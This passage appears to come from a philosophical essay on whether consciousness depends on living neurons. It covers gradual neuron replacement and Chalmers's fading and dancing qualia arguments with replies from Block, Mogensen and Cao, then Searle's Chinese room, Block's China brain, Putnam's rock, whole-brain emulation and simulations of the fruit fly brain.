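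Suppose scientists grew a whole brain with artificial versions of the signals it needed, and its response to a pulse was as complex as an awake person's. They could then switch off the artificial senses and hold the blood supply steady, so that the brain had nothing to sense or regulate. If the complex responses continued for days, that would suggest a brain needs a body only while it is growing. If slow waves replaced them, the researchers could stimulate the brainstem to test whether the brain had lost only something that kept it awake.

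Neither result would be conclusive, because a grown brain, like an organoid, probably couldn't tell anyone what it had experienced. Even if surgeons implanted it and the patient eventually learned to speak, she might not remember her time in the vat, just as other people don't remember the womb.

The dispute over whether the body is part of consciousness therefore matters most before surgeons implant the grown brain. Afterward, the brain would have a living body to regulate, with working senses and muscles, so even someone who considers the body part of consciousness could not object that it lacked one. The remaining worry is about how the brain developed, and it would be smaller if surgeons implanted the brain early enough for the body to help shape it.

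## Replacing neurons one by one with artificial parts

All the cases so far kept living neurons and changed their arrangement, their history or the body around them. Replacing an ordinary person's neurons with artificial parts removes the living neurons but keeps her body, her memories and the pattern of signals in her brain, so it tests whether living neurons are necessary for consciousness.

Pylyshyn (1980), in *The ‘causal power’ of machines*, used gradual neuron replacement to object to Searle's argument that a mind needs the causal powers of a brain and not just the right program. If chips with the same inputs and outputs replaced more and more of someone's brain cells, she would probably keep talking exactly as before. Pylyshyn thought Searle's view implied that she would eventually stop meaning anything by her words, which he found astonishing. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading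 Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, based two arguments about experience on the same kind of replacement.

Both arguments defend a principle that Chalmers calls organisational invariance. If a system is conscious, then any other system with the same fine-grained functional organisation has exactly the same kind of experience. To specify an organisation, we list a number of parts, the states each part can be in, and a rule for how each part's state depends on what came before. If *s*<sub>i</sub>(*t*) is the state of part *i* at time *t*, and *u*(*t*) is the input from outside, the rule has the form

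*s*<sub>i</sub>(*t* + 1) = *F*<sub>i</sub>(*s*<sub>1</sub>(*t*), …, *s*<sub>n</sub>(*t*), *u*(*t*)).

Two systems are functional duplicates if the same rules describe both and their parts are in matching states. If the states didn't have to match, a woman's sleeping twin could count as her duplicate. The rules don't specify what the parts are made of, but the parts have to be small enough for the rules to determine everything the system is disposed to do. Chalmers thinks single neurons are probably small enough.

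### Fading qualia

Philosophers use the word "qualia" for the qualities of experience, such as the way red looks. The fading argument begins by assuming the opposite of what Chalmers wants to show:

1. A silicon duplicate of a conscious person, called Robot, has no experience.
2. Surgeons replace one of the person's neurons with a chip. Tiny converters turn incoming electrical and chemical signals into digital ones and turn the chip's output back again. The chip responds to every input as the neuron would have done.
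3. They replace a neighbouring neuron and join the two chips directly, with no converters in between. They go on until no neurons remain. If the brain's support cells affect its signals, those go too.
4. The organisation is the same at every stage, so the patient behaves the same at every stage. If making a judgement is a matter of how the brain processes information, she also makes the same judgements about her own experience.
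5. The patient at the end is Robot, who feels nothing. Her experience must have disappeared along the way, either all at once or gradually.

If the patient's experience disappeared all at once, replacing a single neuron would end a rich experience. Surgeons could then turn the experience on and off by switching between that neuron and its chip. They could even replace the neuron bit by bit, until replacing just a few molecules ended the experience. Chalmers finds this very implausible, because no known fundamental law contains such a jump and any particular threshold would be arbitrary.

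Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, discusses an attempt by the philosophers Sebastián and Martínez to make a sudden loss less mysterious. They imagine that the vividness of experience, *H*, changes according to

d*H*/d*t* = *LH* + *H*³ − *H*⁵,

where *L* represents the number of active neurons on some suitable scale. Vividness settles where the right-hand side is zero. One such value is *H* = 0. The other stable value satisfies *H*² = (1 + √(1 + 4*L*))/2, which has a solution only if *L* is at least −1/4. As *L* falls from 0 to −1/4, vividness slips from 1 to about 0.7, and the slightest further fall sends it down to zero. A tiny physical change can therefore have a large effect without any jump in the laws. But Mogensen sees no reason to think that experience obeys an equation like this one. Vividness would also still pass through every value between 0.7 and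 zero, so the patient would have faded experiences on the way, if only briefly.

The remaining possibility is that experience fades gradually. Chalmers imagines Joe, who is halfway through the series and watching a basketball game. Joe exclaims about the bright red and yellow uniforms, but he sees only a tepid pink and a murky brown. He complains of a throbbing headache but feels only the mildest twinge. He is thinking clearly and paying attention, yet he is wrong about nearly everything he experiences. We know of nobody like this. People's experiences do become less vivid as they fall asleep, but their abilities decline at the same time, while Joe can still tell apart shades that look identical to him. Chalmers concludes that experience most likely doesn't fade at all, in which case Robot is conscious and the assumption in step 1 was false.

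Searle had described a different possibility. The patient might realise with horror that she was going blind, try to shout it, and hear her own voice calmly reporting a red object. She would be right about her experience but unable to act on what she knew. Chalmers replies that nothing in her brain could account for this new belief. The remaining neurons are doing just what they did when she was enjoying the game, and Searle surely wouldn't say that the chips are having the horrified thoughts. She could not be trapped in this way unless beliefs can change independently of everything the brain does.

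People with Anton syndrome are blind because of damage to the brain's visual areas, but they insist they can see, and they make up descriptions of the room. Chalmers says these patients aren't reasoning normally, whereas Joe is. That distinction is one of the main points in dispute.

### Dancing qualia

Even a successful fading argument would show only that Robot has vivid experiences, not that they match the original person's. Robot might see blue where she saw red. Patients with only some neurons replaced would then see colours in between, just as bright and as easy to tell apart, and none would be badly wrong about anything.

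To rule this out, Chalmers imagines a series of versions of the person with 0%, 10%, 20% and so on of the brain replaced. Ten steps can't lead from red to blue if every one of them is too small to notice. So at least two neighbours in the series have noticeably different experiences, although only a tenth of the brain differs between them. He then imagines surgeons taking the one of these two with fewer chips and installing a spare silicon circuit that duplicates that tenth, with a switch that decides which of the two circuits is connected to the rest of her brain. When she looks at an apple and flips the switch back and forth, her experience of it alternates between red and blue. But the rest of her brain receives the same signals in both positions, so she doesn't notice or report any change.

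Chalmers considered this even harder to believe than Joe's condition, because the change is large and sudden and she is looking straight at it. According to Mogensen, he has since come to think the fading argument is stronger.

Chalmers acknowledges some gaps in the argument. Replacing half the brain at once might create a new person, whom we wouldn't expect to notice a change, so the steps have to be fairly small. Slight differences in shade could then go unnoticed. The switch also can't alter the patient's past, so the argument doesn't apply to theories like Dretske's that tie experience to history.

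Suppose someone did this and reported that the apple had stayed red. Chalmers thinks her report would be hard to dispute, but the set-up guarantees that she would give it whether or not her experience changed, so it isn't evidence for either answer. The argument therefore depends on the prior claim that a rational, attentive person would notice the change.

Chalmers has a further argument for that claim. The molecules in an ordinary brain change constantly while its organisation stays much the same. If such changes could alter experience without our noticing, the colours we experience might be changing right now. A biological naturalist can answer that ordinary turnover replaces a living neuron's molecules with others of the same kind, and that replacing the neuron with a chip is a much bigger change. This blocks the inference from molecular turnover to chips, but the biological naturalist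 still needs a reason to think the difference between living and non-living parts matters to experience.

### What follows if the arguments work

If both arguments succeed, organisation at the level of the replaced parts is sufficient for consciousness and determines what that consciousness is like. It is sufficient by natural law, not by logic. The story about Joe is very implausible but not contradictory, and Chalmers also relies on the fact that people with this organisation are conscious, which isn't a truth of logic. Dualists can accept his conclusion as easily as physicalists can, and zombies remain logically possible.

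The conclusion is also conditional on a chip-based brain having a human brain's organisation, and it leaves open whether any chip-based brain could. Chalmers accepts this. If silicon can't do what neurons do, a silicon brain isn't a functional duplicate and the principle doesn't apply to it. Someone could therefore accept his argument and still believe that living neurons are an indispensable enabling condition for consciousness, because nothing else can fill their role.

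It is less clear what the arguments imply about the critical level, because they don't depend on replacing one neuron at a time. Surgeons could replace a cubic centimetre of cortex with a single device that sent the same signals across the boundary. The rest of the brain would carry on as before, and the patient would say the same things. If her experience had faded, she would be as badly wrong about it as Joe. Yet most of the organisation inside that block would be gone. If this reasoning is sound for ever larger blocks, we end up with one device that has nothing in common with a brain except its behaviour, and few functionalists think that is enough. A defender of the arguments can stop at a smaller block, on the grounds that replacing a larger one would also replace some of the processes that make up the patient's judgements. But we would then need to know which processes those are, and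 we can't learn that from the thought experiment.

### Whether Joe could be wrong

The philosopher Ned Block thinks the arguments assume what they have to prove. According to Godfrey-Smith's summary of the objection in *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds* (2023), unchanged behaviour can't settle whether new hardware could change experience while behaviour stays the same. Mogensen reports a more specific version. Chalmers says Joe has no impairment because his organisation is normal. Block replies that Joe's introspection is failing completely, which looks like an impairment. Only someone who already thinks organisation is all that matters would conclude that Joe is unimpaired.

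This is a fair objection to the word "impairment", but it doesn't refute the argument. Chalmers offers his thought experiments as a guide to what is plausible and says they aren't a proof. It would still be strange if clear-headed people could be so wrong about a headache. Mogensen agrees with Block about the flaw but wouldn't be surprised if someone repaired it.

I think the more damaging problem is where our confidence in introspection comes from.

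Everyone whose reports we have come to trust has had living neurons. A sceptic already distrusts Robot, who sincerely claims to have vivid experiences, and so needs a reason to trust Joe, who makes the same claims because of the same organisation. Joe is conscious and Robot, by assumption, isn't. But this is a reason to trust Joe only if being conscious makes a person's reports more accurate, and in this case it has no effect on what Joe says.

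The dancing argument also confuses a change of experience with an experience of change, though one can occur without the other. To notice that an apple has turned blue, someone has to compare how it looks now with how it looked a moment ago. The switch leaves the processes that make this comparison with the same inputs as before, so they detect no change even if the experience has changed. *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge* (Schwitzgebel, 2010) similarly argues that if the signals reaching the front of the brain are exactly the same, it isn't absurd to suppose that introspection would miss a real difference.

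How convincing this is depends partly on where in the brain experience arises. Mogensen discusses the neuroscientist Victor Lamme's theory that activity within the visual areas at the back of the brain can be conscious by itself, even if the processes behind reports never access it. Experience and judgement could then fail to match even in healthy people, and Joe would be less unusual. If experience instead requires activity across the whole brain, including the parts that produce judgements, it is harder to see how one could change so much without the other.

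### Mogensen's way out

Mogensen doesn't want to say that anyone is badly wrong about their experience. He compares replacing neurons with artificial parts to replacing a bronze statue of Aristotle with gold, one imperceptible piece at a time. The statue starts as a bronze of Aristotle and ends up not being a bronze at all. Somewhere in the middle there is no fact about whether it is still a bronze, but it is never a bronze of anyone else.

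Suppose that the experience of watching the basketball game is a certain pattern of brain activity, as water is H₂O. The pattern stays the same throughout the operation, but it becomes less and less clear whether it still counts as *brain* activity, since more and more of the active material is silicon. It therefore becomes indeterminate whether Joe has the original, vivid experience, but he definitely has no other experience in its place, such as seeing a tepid pink. If *X*<sub>i</sub> is the patient after *i* steps and *E* is the vivid experience, the statement "*X*<sub>i</sub> has *E* and *X*<sub>i+1</sub> does not" isn't true for any *i*, so there is no sudden loss. There is also no stage at which the patient is definitely conscious and mistaken about what his experience is like.

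Some philosophers think that vague words have sharp boundaries that we can't discover. On this view, there is a particular neuron whose replacement makes experience vanish suddenly. Mogensen argues that this is less of a problem than it seems. If he writes "Teru is wearing brightly colored yellow socks" repeatedly in ever fainter pencil, the writing fades, but the socks it describes stay bright yellow until there is no longer a sentence on the page. An experience might likewise represent bright colours until whatever carries it has decayed too far to represent anything.

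This assumes that surgeons replace neurons throughout the brain. If they first replaced every neuron involved in vision, Joe would apparently be blind but still able to hear the crowd, and unaware that anything was missing. To avoid this result, Mogensen needs holism, the view that each part of an experience is conscious only because it belongs to a conscious whole. On that view, Joe's hearing is conscious only if the whole pattern, including its silicon part, still counts as brain activity. Someone blinded by a stroke differs because her brain forms a whole that contains no visual information.

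Holism is controversial, but it is awkward for Chalmers to reject because he has defended a version of it. Block rejects it, but he favours a theory like Lamme's, which makes errors like Joe's easier to accept even without holism.

The drawback of this reply is that it allows borderline cases of consciousness, just as there are borderline cases of bronze statues. Many philosophers, including Chalmers and Searle, think experience can't be borderline, because either there is something it is like to be Joe or there isn't. Mogensen answers that a sharp boundary is hard to believe anyway, since evolution went from single cells to people in tiny steps. His argument shows that a biological theory can withstand the thought experiment, but it gives no reason to think that neural tissue matters. Whether the statue counts as a bronze makes no difference to its shape, and someone who isn't already drawn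 to a biological theory may wonder why a similar question about Joe should decide whether he feels anything.

### What a neuron does besides fire

A different objection is that no chip could do everything a neuron does. Godfrey-Smith thinks it makes no sense to speak of a perfect functional duplicate in different hardware, because functional similarity is a matter of degree. A chip might respond a millisecond late, or two processes that used to coincide might happen at slightly different times, and either would change what the system does. Experience could change "first a little, then a lot" as surgeons replace more neurons and these differences accumulate.

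Godfrey-Smith reports Chalmers's reply that neurons are noisy. The same neuron would respond slightly differently in the same circumstances, so a chip only has to stay within the range of responses the neuron might have produced. Godfrey-Smith answers that neurons also change with use and never respond to the same stimulus in quite the same way twice, so matching one response is much easier than matching how a cell develops over years.

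Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, argues that evolution has tangled the brain's handling of information together with its metabolism, which limits what else could do the same job. She takes no position on organisational invariance. Her claim is that the organisation itself may be impossible to reproduce in very different materials. Several kinds of example support it:

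- Neurons can release nitric oxide, a gas that passes straight through cell membranes. It affects nearby cells whether or not a synapse (a junction for passing signals between neurons) connects them, and it also widens blood vessels. A chip with wires in place of synapses would neither send nor receive this signal.
- ATP, the molecule that delivers energy inside cells, also carries signals between neurons and the support cells around them. One substance has two jobs, and a shortage affects both.
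- Some firing may protect the neuron itself. In 2023, Chaitanya Chintaluri and Tim Vogels proposed that when a neuron receives little input and uses little energy, its mitochondria, which produce ATP, back up and generate harmful by-products. Firing a spike, the brief electrical pulse that neurons send to one another, uses energy and relieves the problem.

The last example is a hypothesis that rests largely on computer models, but it illustrates the difficulty. Other neurons respond to the protective spikes, so a chip would have to fire at the same moments even though it has no mitochondria to protect. To do that, it would have to model the energy supply of the neuron it replaced.

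These objections are stronger against the exact version of the argument than against an approximate one. If Joe still talked sensibly about the game despite tiny differences in timing, but his experience had faded to almost nothing, he would still be wrong about nearly everything he was experiencing. Small differences in function don't explain such a large error. If the differences instead built up until he became confused or stopped speaking, the chips would have failed to reproduce what his neurons did, and we would learn nothing about organisational invariance. So Godfrey-Smith gives us a good reason not to expect *identical* experience after a real operation, but a weaker reason to expect no experience at all.

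### What it costs to copy more

The obvious response to each example is to build a better part. If nitric oxide matters, engineers can add a sensor and a supply of the gas. If the cell's energy matters, they can model it. Chalmers responds this way when he says that surgeons should also replace support cells if they turn out to play a role. This response is legitimate, but each addition reduces the number of materials that could be used to make the part.

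| What the part has to match | What it needs | What could still serve |
|---|---|---|
| Times of spikes | Fast electronics | Many kinds of circuit |
| Chemical signals to nearby cells | Ways to release and detect each chemical | Circuits with chemical equipment |
| Effects of energy supply | A model of metabolism, or something like metabolism | Much more complex circuits, or devices that run on similar chemistry |
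| Growth, learning and wear over years | Ways to form and remove connections and respond to damage | Perhaps only something close to an artificial cell |

At the bottom of the table, the principle of organisational invariance may still be true, but it no longer does much to support the idea that the substrate doesn't matter. Cao notes that a very fine-grained functionalism pushes us towards the view that only biological systems have minds. A functionalist and a biological naturalist might then agree about whether any system we could build is conscious, and disagree only about why.

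Software could avoid some of this. Once surgeons have replaced a whole region, nitric oxide no longer needs to drift between the chips inside it, because a program can calculate what the gas would have done. Real chemistry would matter only at the border with living tissue. But Cao points out that simulating even a single interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond takes an enormous amount of computation. If the simulation had to model molecules, a chip might be too slow or too large to replace a neuron. Seth adds that a digital computer can generally only approximate continuous processes, such as electromagnetic fields. Engineers could use analogue parts, which handle continuous quantities directly, but then not just any hardware would do.

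Chalmers doesn't think a lack of room would matter to the principle, since it is a technical obstacle. That seems right for the claim that organisation would be sufficient for consciousness, but a lack of room matters a great deal for predicting whether any particular machine would be conscious.

A defender can also decline to copy more detail, arguing that much of it makes no difference to experience because chemistry and timing already vary between conscious people. But those people all have living brains, so the variation shows that experience tolerates small differences in metabolism. It doesn't show that experience can occur without metabolism.

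### Artificial neurons so far

Engineers have been connecting artificial neurons to living ones for more than 25 years. In 2000, Attila Szücs and colleagues built an electronic neuron whose bursts of activity resembled those of cells in the small circuit that sets the rhythm of a lobster's stomach muscles. They connected it to the living cells through an artificial synapse so that each could influence the other. When they had disrupted the circuit's normal rhythm, adding the electronic neuron could restore it. The artificial part filled a neuron's role in a living circuit, but the role was narrow because the test was whether a steady rhythm returned.

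Kamal Abu-Hassan and colleagues aimed for a closer match in 2019. They recorded from rat neurons, some from the hippocampus and some from the circuits that control breathing, and used the recordings to set the properties of artificial ion channels on an analogue chip. The chip responded almost identically to the living cells across a wide range of injected currents. But a current injected at one point is much simpler than the input a neuron gets in a brain, where thousands of synapses may be active at different places on its branches. The chip also didn't grow, learn or exchange chemicals with its surroundings.

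Those branches do much of a neuron's computation. In 2021, David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London trained artificial neural networks to predict when a detailed computer model of a neuron from a rat's cortex would fire, to the nearest millisecond, given the signals arriving at all its synapses. They needed networks between five and eight layers deep. When they removed one type of receptor from the model neuron, a much shallower network was enough. Their result shows that a single artificial part can reproduce a complicated pattern of inputs and outputs, but not that it would match a living cell, whose synapses change and whose chemistry varies.

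More recent devices are physically closer to neurons. In 2025, Jun Yao's group at the University of Massachusetts Amherst reported an artificial neuron, built with protein wires from bacteria, that runs at about a tenth of a volt, similar to the voltages in living cells. Low voltages make it easier to connect a device to tissue without amplifying the signals first. The group connected the artificial neuron to heart muscle cells in a dish, and it responded to their signals. But they didn't use it to replace a neuron in a brain circuit.

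None of these parts comes close to matching a neuron in every situation a brain meets. To test for such a match, researchers would have to compare a part with its living counterpart for years, during sleep, fever, learning and oxygen shortage. Nobody has replaced even one neuron in an awake person's cortex with an equivalent part.

### Replacing neurons with grown ones

Surgeons may be able to replace large parts of a brain with living tissue long before they can do it with chips. If Hébert's plan worked, a patient could have a neocortex made entirely of laboratory-grown neurons. If she stayed conscious, recognised her family and said that nothing had changed, that would show that a person can do without the neocortical neurons she was born with.

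It wouldn't help us decide whether consciousness requires living neurons, because she would have had them at every stage. The new cells would release nitric oxide, burn sugar and fire to protect themselves just as the old ones did. Computational functionalists and biological naturalists could each explain the result, as they could with a brain grown whole.

The ordinary turnover of molecules in the brain can't settle the question either. Most neurons in the human cortex last a lifetime. They replace most of their proteins, many within days or weeks, but the cells stay alive throughout.

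## Whether a computer simulation of a brain would be conscious

A chip that replaces a neuron exchanges signals with the same neighbours. In a simulation on an ordinary computer, each neuron is a set of numbers in memory rather than a physical part connected to its neighbours, and a program changes those numbers as the neuron's state would have changed.

### What a simulation keeps and drops

A very simple simulation might track one number per neuron, *v*, which stands for the voltage across the cell's membrane. For a neuron with two inputs, the program could use the rule

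*v*(*t* + 1) = 0.9*v*(*t*) + 0.3*s*<sub>1</sub>(*t*) + 0.3*s*<sub>2</sub>(*t*),

where *s*<sub>1</sub> is 1 if the first input neuron has just fired and 0 if it hasn't, and *s*<sub>2</sub> does the same for the second. When *v* reaches 1, the program records a spike and resets *v* to 0. If *v* is 0.5 and both inputs fire, the new value is 1.05, so the simulated neuron fires. If only one of them fires, the new value is 0.75 and the neuron stays silent.

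The simulation keeps the state variable and the update rule but not the voltage, which in a living neuron is a difference in charge between the inside and outside of the cell. The computer represents the voltage with a number that could be stored anywhere in memory. To simulate a spike, the processor reads one number and changes another, so no spike travels along a fibre.

*Is the mind a program?* gives a more general definition, which we can write with a coarse-graining rule *g* that drops some of the brain's details. If *T*(*s*) is the detailed state that follows *s*, a program *P* simulates the brain at that level of description if

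*P*(*g*(*s*)) = *g*(*T*(*s*)).

In other words, we get the same answer whether we simplify the brain's state and then run the program, or let the brain run and then simplify its state. This works only if the discarded details never affect the ones the program keeps. For instance, a program that tracks only firing couldn't predict how a drug would affect the two neurons with different ion channels.

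### Water pipes, storms and calculators

Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, imagined himself locked in a room, following English instructions for answering questions in Chinese. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. He concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding. Some critics replied that the right program would simulate every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle then imagined a network of water pipes in which each connection stands for a synapse. A man looks up which valves to turn, and the Chinese answers come out at the far end. Searle thought it absurd to say that the man and the pipes together understood Chinese. In his view, the pipes copy the formal pattern of the firings but not the brain's power to produce mental states.

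This argument is about understanding and doesn't automatically apply to experience. A program might understand Chinese without feeling anything, and a robot might have a dog's feelings without having language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* notes that Searle later restated his conclusion in terms of consciousness, although the 1980 argument doesn't directly support that change.

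Searle's water-pipe example is less persuasive than his Chinese room. The man in the room can tell us that he doesn't understand Chinese, but the man operating the valves is only one part of the system, and no single neuron understands English either. Searle replies that the man could memorise the whole network and imagine the firings, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. But nobody could memorise billions of neurons, so it is hard to be confident about what would happen if someone did. A critic can also say that the memorised network would support a second mind that the man knows nothing about. If we asked in Chinese what it could see, the answer might differ from the one the man gives in English. That would be a reason to distinguish two speakers, but not to think that the second one feels anything.

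Searle's best-known point is more general. A simulated rainstorm leaves nobody wet and a simulated fire burns nothing down, so he saw no reason to think a simulated mind would be a mind. He allowed that Martians might have minds made of different material, and that engineers might produce consciousness with different chemistry. But he thought the engineers would have to duplicate the brain's causal powers, and that a program could no more do that than a simulation of lactation could produce milk.

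Chandaria and colleagues compare the storm with a desktop calculator. If a program simulates the calculator's logic gates and someone types in 2 + 2, the program really adds the numbers and gets 4. Digital money is also real money, though a digital tikka masala isn't real food. A simulation reproduces a thing if it keeps whatever makes the thing what it is, which for a calculator is only the right steps but for a storm includes water and wind.

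The calculator example shows that a simulated X can also be a real X, but not that consciousness is like addition. Whether a simulated brain is more like the calculator or the storm depends on whether computation determines if a system is conscious, so neither comparison can settle that question. Searle would also dispute part of the calculator comparison. He says his adding machine "has calculating capacities, but no intentionality", meaning that its states aren't about anything, and the 4 it prints stands for a number only because people interpret it that way.

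A simulated storm can't produce real rain, but a simulated brain connected to a robot could move the robot's arms. A simulation can therefore do the brain's job of controlling a body. Whether it can also produce experience depends on whether experience comes with doing that job, which is disputed.

### A nation that works like a brain

In *The China Brain*, Block (1978) imagined a body that looks human from the outside. Inside its head, the sensory nerves switch on lights and buttons control the muscles. A crowd of little men follows a machine table, which is a list of rules that give an output and a next state for every combination of current state and input. Each man has one rule. For example, if a card on the wall reads G and light 17 comes on, one man presses button 191 and replaces the card with one that reads M. The table describes a real person, so the body behaves as that person would.

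In the larger version, a billion people in China take over these jobs for an hour, using two-way radios and satellites that display the current state. Block doubted that there would be anything it is like to be this system. If there isn't, having a person's functional organisation isn't sufficient for consciousness.

In many later versions of Block's thought experiment, including the Stanford Encyclopedia's, each citizen plays the part of a neuron and phones the people on a list. In Block's own version, only one person acts at each step, and a single symbol gives the state of the whole system. When people stand in for neurons, many act at once, and the pattern of calls matches the pattern of signals in a brain. A functionalist who requires fine-grained organisation could therefore deny that Block's nation is conscious and still think that one whose citizens act as neurons is.

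Both versions require an unrealistic number of people. According to Sayan (1987), in *A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument*, Paul and Patricia Churchland replied that a machine table complex enough for a mind would need at least 10<sup>30,000,000</sup> people. Machine tables grow this quickly because every state of the whole system needs its own rules. A hundred million parts, each either on or off, already have 2<sup>100,000,000</sup> combined states, which is about the Churchlands' number. The Churchlands argue that we can't picture such a crowd, so we can't infer much about it from our feeling that a mere billion people wouldn't be conscious. Using one person per neuron instead would take 86 billion people, roughly ten times the world's population.

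The nation would also be very slow. If each call took a second and stood for a thousandth of a second of brain activity, an hour of calling would cover 3.6 seconds of thought. The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks this slowness misleads us. Someone who waves a magnet by hand produces electromagnetic waves but no visible light, because the hand moves too slowly, and would be wrong to conclude that light can't consist of such waves. Dennett thinks speed is essential to intelligence, because slow thinkers can't cope with their surroundings. But a slow mind could cope in a slow world, and Block replies that we might meet aliens whose conversations we could follow only in time-lapse films. Block seems right about experience, since it is hard to see why running the same process more slowly would abolish it.

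The most serious objection is that we have no reason to trust our intuitions about such systems. The philosopher David Cole imagined that each of his neurons was conscious and knew what it was doing. Those neurons would find it incredible that together they produced another mind that understood English, yet they would be wrong. Block concedes that grey, quivering brain tissue doesn't look capable of experience either. But he replies that we know from our own case that brains can be conscious, and we have no such knowledge about nations. He adds that the nation's screams aren't good evidence of pain, because its designers built it to imitate someone who screams.

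These replies weaken Block's argument more than they support functionalism. If our intuitions about huge, slow systems are unreliable, they aren't evidence either way about whether the nation is conscious. A functionalist still needs a reason to think that organisation is enough for consciousness, such as the argument from gradual replacement.

### What it takes to carry out a computation

If carrying out the right computation makes a system conscious, we need to know which physical systems carry out which computations. In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that nearly every physical system carries out every computation. Chalmers sets out this argument and replies to it in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996). A finite-state automaton is an abstract machine with a fixed list of states and rules for moving between them. Putnam's example has two states, A and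 B, and alternates between them.

Between 12:00 and 12:07, a rock's exact physical state never repeats, because light and gravity from its surroundings keep changing it slightly. We can call its states in the seven successive minutes *r*<sub>1</sub> to *r*<sub>7</sub>, and define "A" as being in *r*<sub>1</sub>, *r*<sub>3</sub>, *r*<sub>5</sub> or *r*<sub>7</sub>, and "B" as being in *r*<sub>2</sub>, *r*<sub>4</sub> or *r*<sub>6</sub>. The rock has then gone through ABABABA, as the automaton would. With other definitions, it could go through the states of any automaton, including one that describes a mind. *Computation, Implementation, Cognition* mentions a further problem, that a person's brain would also carry out infinitely many other computations, each of which would constitute a different mind.

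Chalmers replies that the rock matches only what the automaton happened to do, when it should also match what the automaton would have done in other circumstances. This is easiest to see if we add an input. Consider a lamp that changes state when someone presses its button and otherwise stays as it is:

| Step | Lamp before | Button | Lamp after | Rock before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | Pressed | On | *r*<sub>1</sub>, *r*<sub>2</sub> |
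| 2 | On | Not pressed | On | *r*<sub>2</sub>, *r*<sub>3</sub> |
| 3 | On | Pressed | Off | *r*<sub>3</sub>, *r*<sub>4</sub> |

If we label *r*<sub>1</sub> and *r*<sub>4</sub> "off" and *r*<sub>2</sub> and *r*<sub>3</sub> "on", the rock matches the lamp at every step. But if nobody had pressed the button at step 1, the lamp would have stayed off. The rock has no button, so it would still have gone from *r*<sub>1</sub> to *r*<sub>2</sub>, which we labeled "on", and would no longer have matched the lamp.

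Even this requirement is too weak. Chalmers shows that a system with the right outputs can meet it for any automaton if it also keeps a record of every input and contains a dial with enough settings. For example, one machine might print 0 whatever number it receives, while another tests whether the number is prime and then prints 0 regardless. If the first machine also had such a record and dial, it would count as carrying out the second machine's calculation, which is hard to believe.

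Chalmers therefore specifies a computation part by part, as he does the functional organisation in his replacement arguments. A system carries out such a computation only if it has a separate physical part for each component, and each part would respond correctly to every combination of states of the others. For an organisation with 86 billion neurons, that means 86 billion parts that could each have been in a different state. Hardly any physical systems meet this condition. On his account, a rock doesn't, but a computer running a detailed brain simulation can, because it stores each neuron's state separately and a change to one would change the others in the right way. There is a separate dispute about whether it matters that these effects all pass through a processor.

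*Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn* gives a simpler explanation of what is wrong with Putnam's argument. His method implies that even the list 1, 2, 3 and so on carries out any computation, if we pair each number with one step. But the pairing only lists the steps, which someone has to work out first. The rock likewise only supplies distinct states to pair with the steps.

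However, appealing to what a system would have done with other inputs creates its own problem. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defends the weaker claim that over a limited time any open system goes through the same sequence of states as an automaton running a particular program. Suppose a conscious computer runs for a minute, and engineers then repeat the run after disabling every component that wasn't needed the first time. Everything that happens is the same, but the machine could no longer have responded correctly to other inputs, so on Chalmers's account it no longer carries out the same computation. Yet it would be strange if removing parts that were doing nothing could end an experience.

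The philosopher Tim Maudlin used a similar case in 1989 to argue that consciousness doesn't depend on computation. Chalmers acknowledges that Maudlin's argument needs a full reply of its own. A functionalist can insist that the idle parts matter, because they make the difference between a system that responds to its surroundings and a recording. That is plausible for intelligence, which is a matter of what a system can do, but less so for a pain that someone is having right now. So Chalmers has a good answer to Putnam's rock, but computational functionalists still need to explain why what a system could have done should affect what it feels.

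### The ladder of detail

Even if computation is enough, a simulation has to include the right details. In *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008), Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom listed eleven levels at which someone could simulate a brain, from large functional modules down to quantum effects. The main rungs, with some of them combined, are:

| Rung | What the simulation would need if this were the critical level |
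|---|---|
| Brain regions | One simple model per region and the connections between regions |
| Groups of neurons | The average activity of each group, without the timing of single spikes |
| Spikes | Each neuron's connections, their changing strengths and a rule for when it fires |
| Electrical state of the cell | Ion channels and voltages along each neuron's branches |
| Chemistry | Transmitters, energy supply, proteins and gene activity |
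| Single molecules | The position and random movement of each molecule |

If simulating the brain as a network of connected regions were enough to produce consciousness, ordinary computers could already do it. Researchers run models with about a hundred connected regions on such machines, and hardly anyone thinks these models feel anything. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that simulating a human brain in real time would take about 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second at the level of spikes, which today's largest supercomputers can reach, about 10<sup>22</sup> for the electrical state of each cell, and 10<sup>43</sup> for single molecules. Most experts at a workshop they held expected that a level of detail between spikes and the cell's chemistry would be enough to reproduce what a brain does.

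This ladder differs from Chandaria and colleagues' five levels of description in that each step down adds variables to a program, and every variable is still a number in a computer. Someone who thinks that consciousness requires the direct physical interactions of a brain, or a living body, will say that no rung is enough, just as simulating a storm molecule by molecule doesn't make anything wet. The ladder is useful only to people who already accept that some computation would be sufficient for consciousness and want to know which one.

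### Simulated flies and mice

In October 2024, the FlyWire consortium published a wiring diagram of the roughly 139,000 neurons and 50 million synapses in an adult fruit fly's brain. Philip Shiu and colleagues used this data to simulate more than 125,000 of the neurons, with a rule much like the one for *v* above. When they activated the simulated neurons that detect sugar, the activity spread to the neurons that make a fly extend its mouthparts to feed. The simulation also reproduced activity in a circuit for grooming the antennae, and experiments on real flies confirmed many of its predictions.

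The team gave every neuron the same basic electrical properties and estimated the strength of each connection by counting synapses. The simulated neurons were silent unless something stimulated them. The simulation left out learning, hunger, and most of the slower chemical signals that change how circuits behave.

Janne Lappalainen and colleagues dealt with missing details differently. They built a network of about 45,000 neurons from the wiring of the fly's visual system, then trained it to detect motion by adjusting the properties they didn't know. The activity of many simulated cell types resembled earlier recordings from flies.

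In March 2026, the company Eon Systems connected Shiu's model to a simulated fly body, which walked, groomed itself and fed. The simulated brain supplied only a few command signals, and separate software turned these into leg movements. The demonstration therefore doesn't show that the brain's wiring alone can produce a fly's movements.

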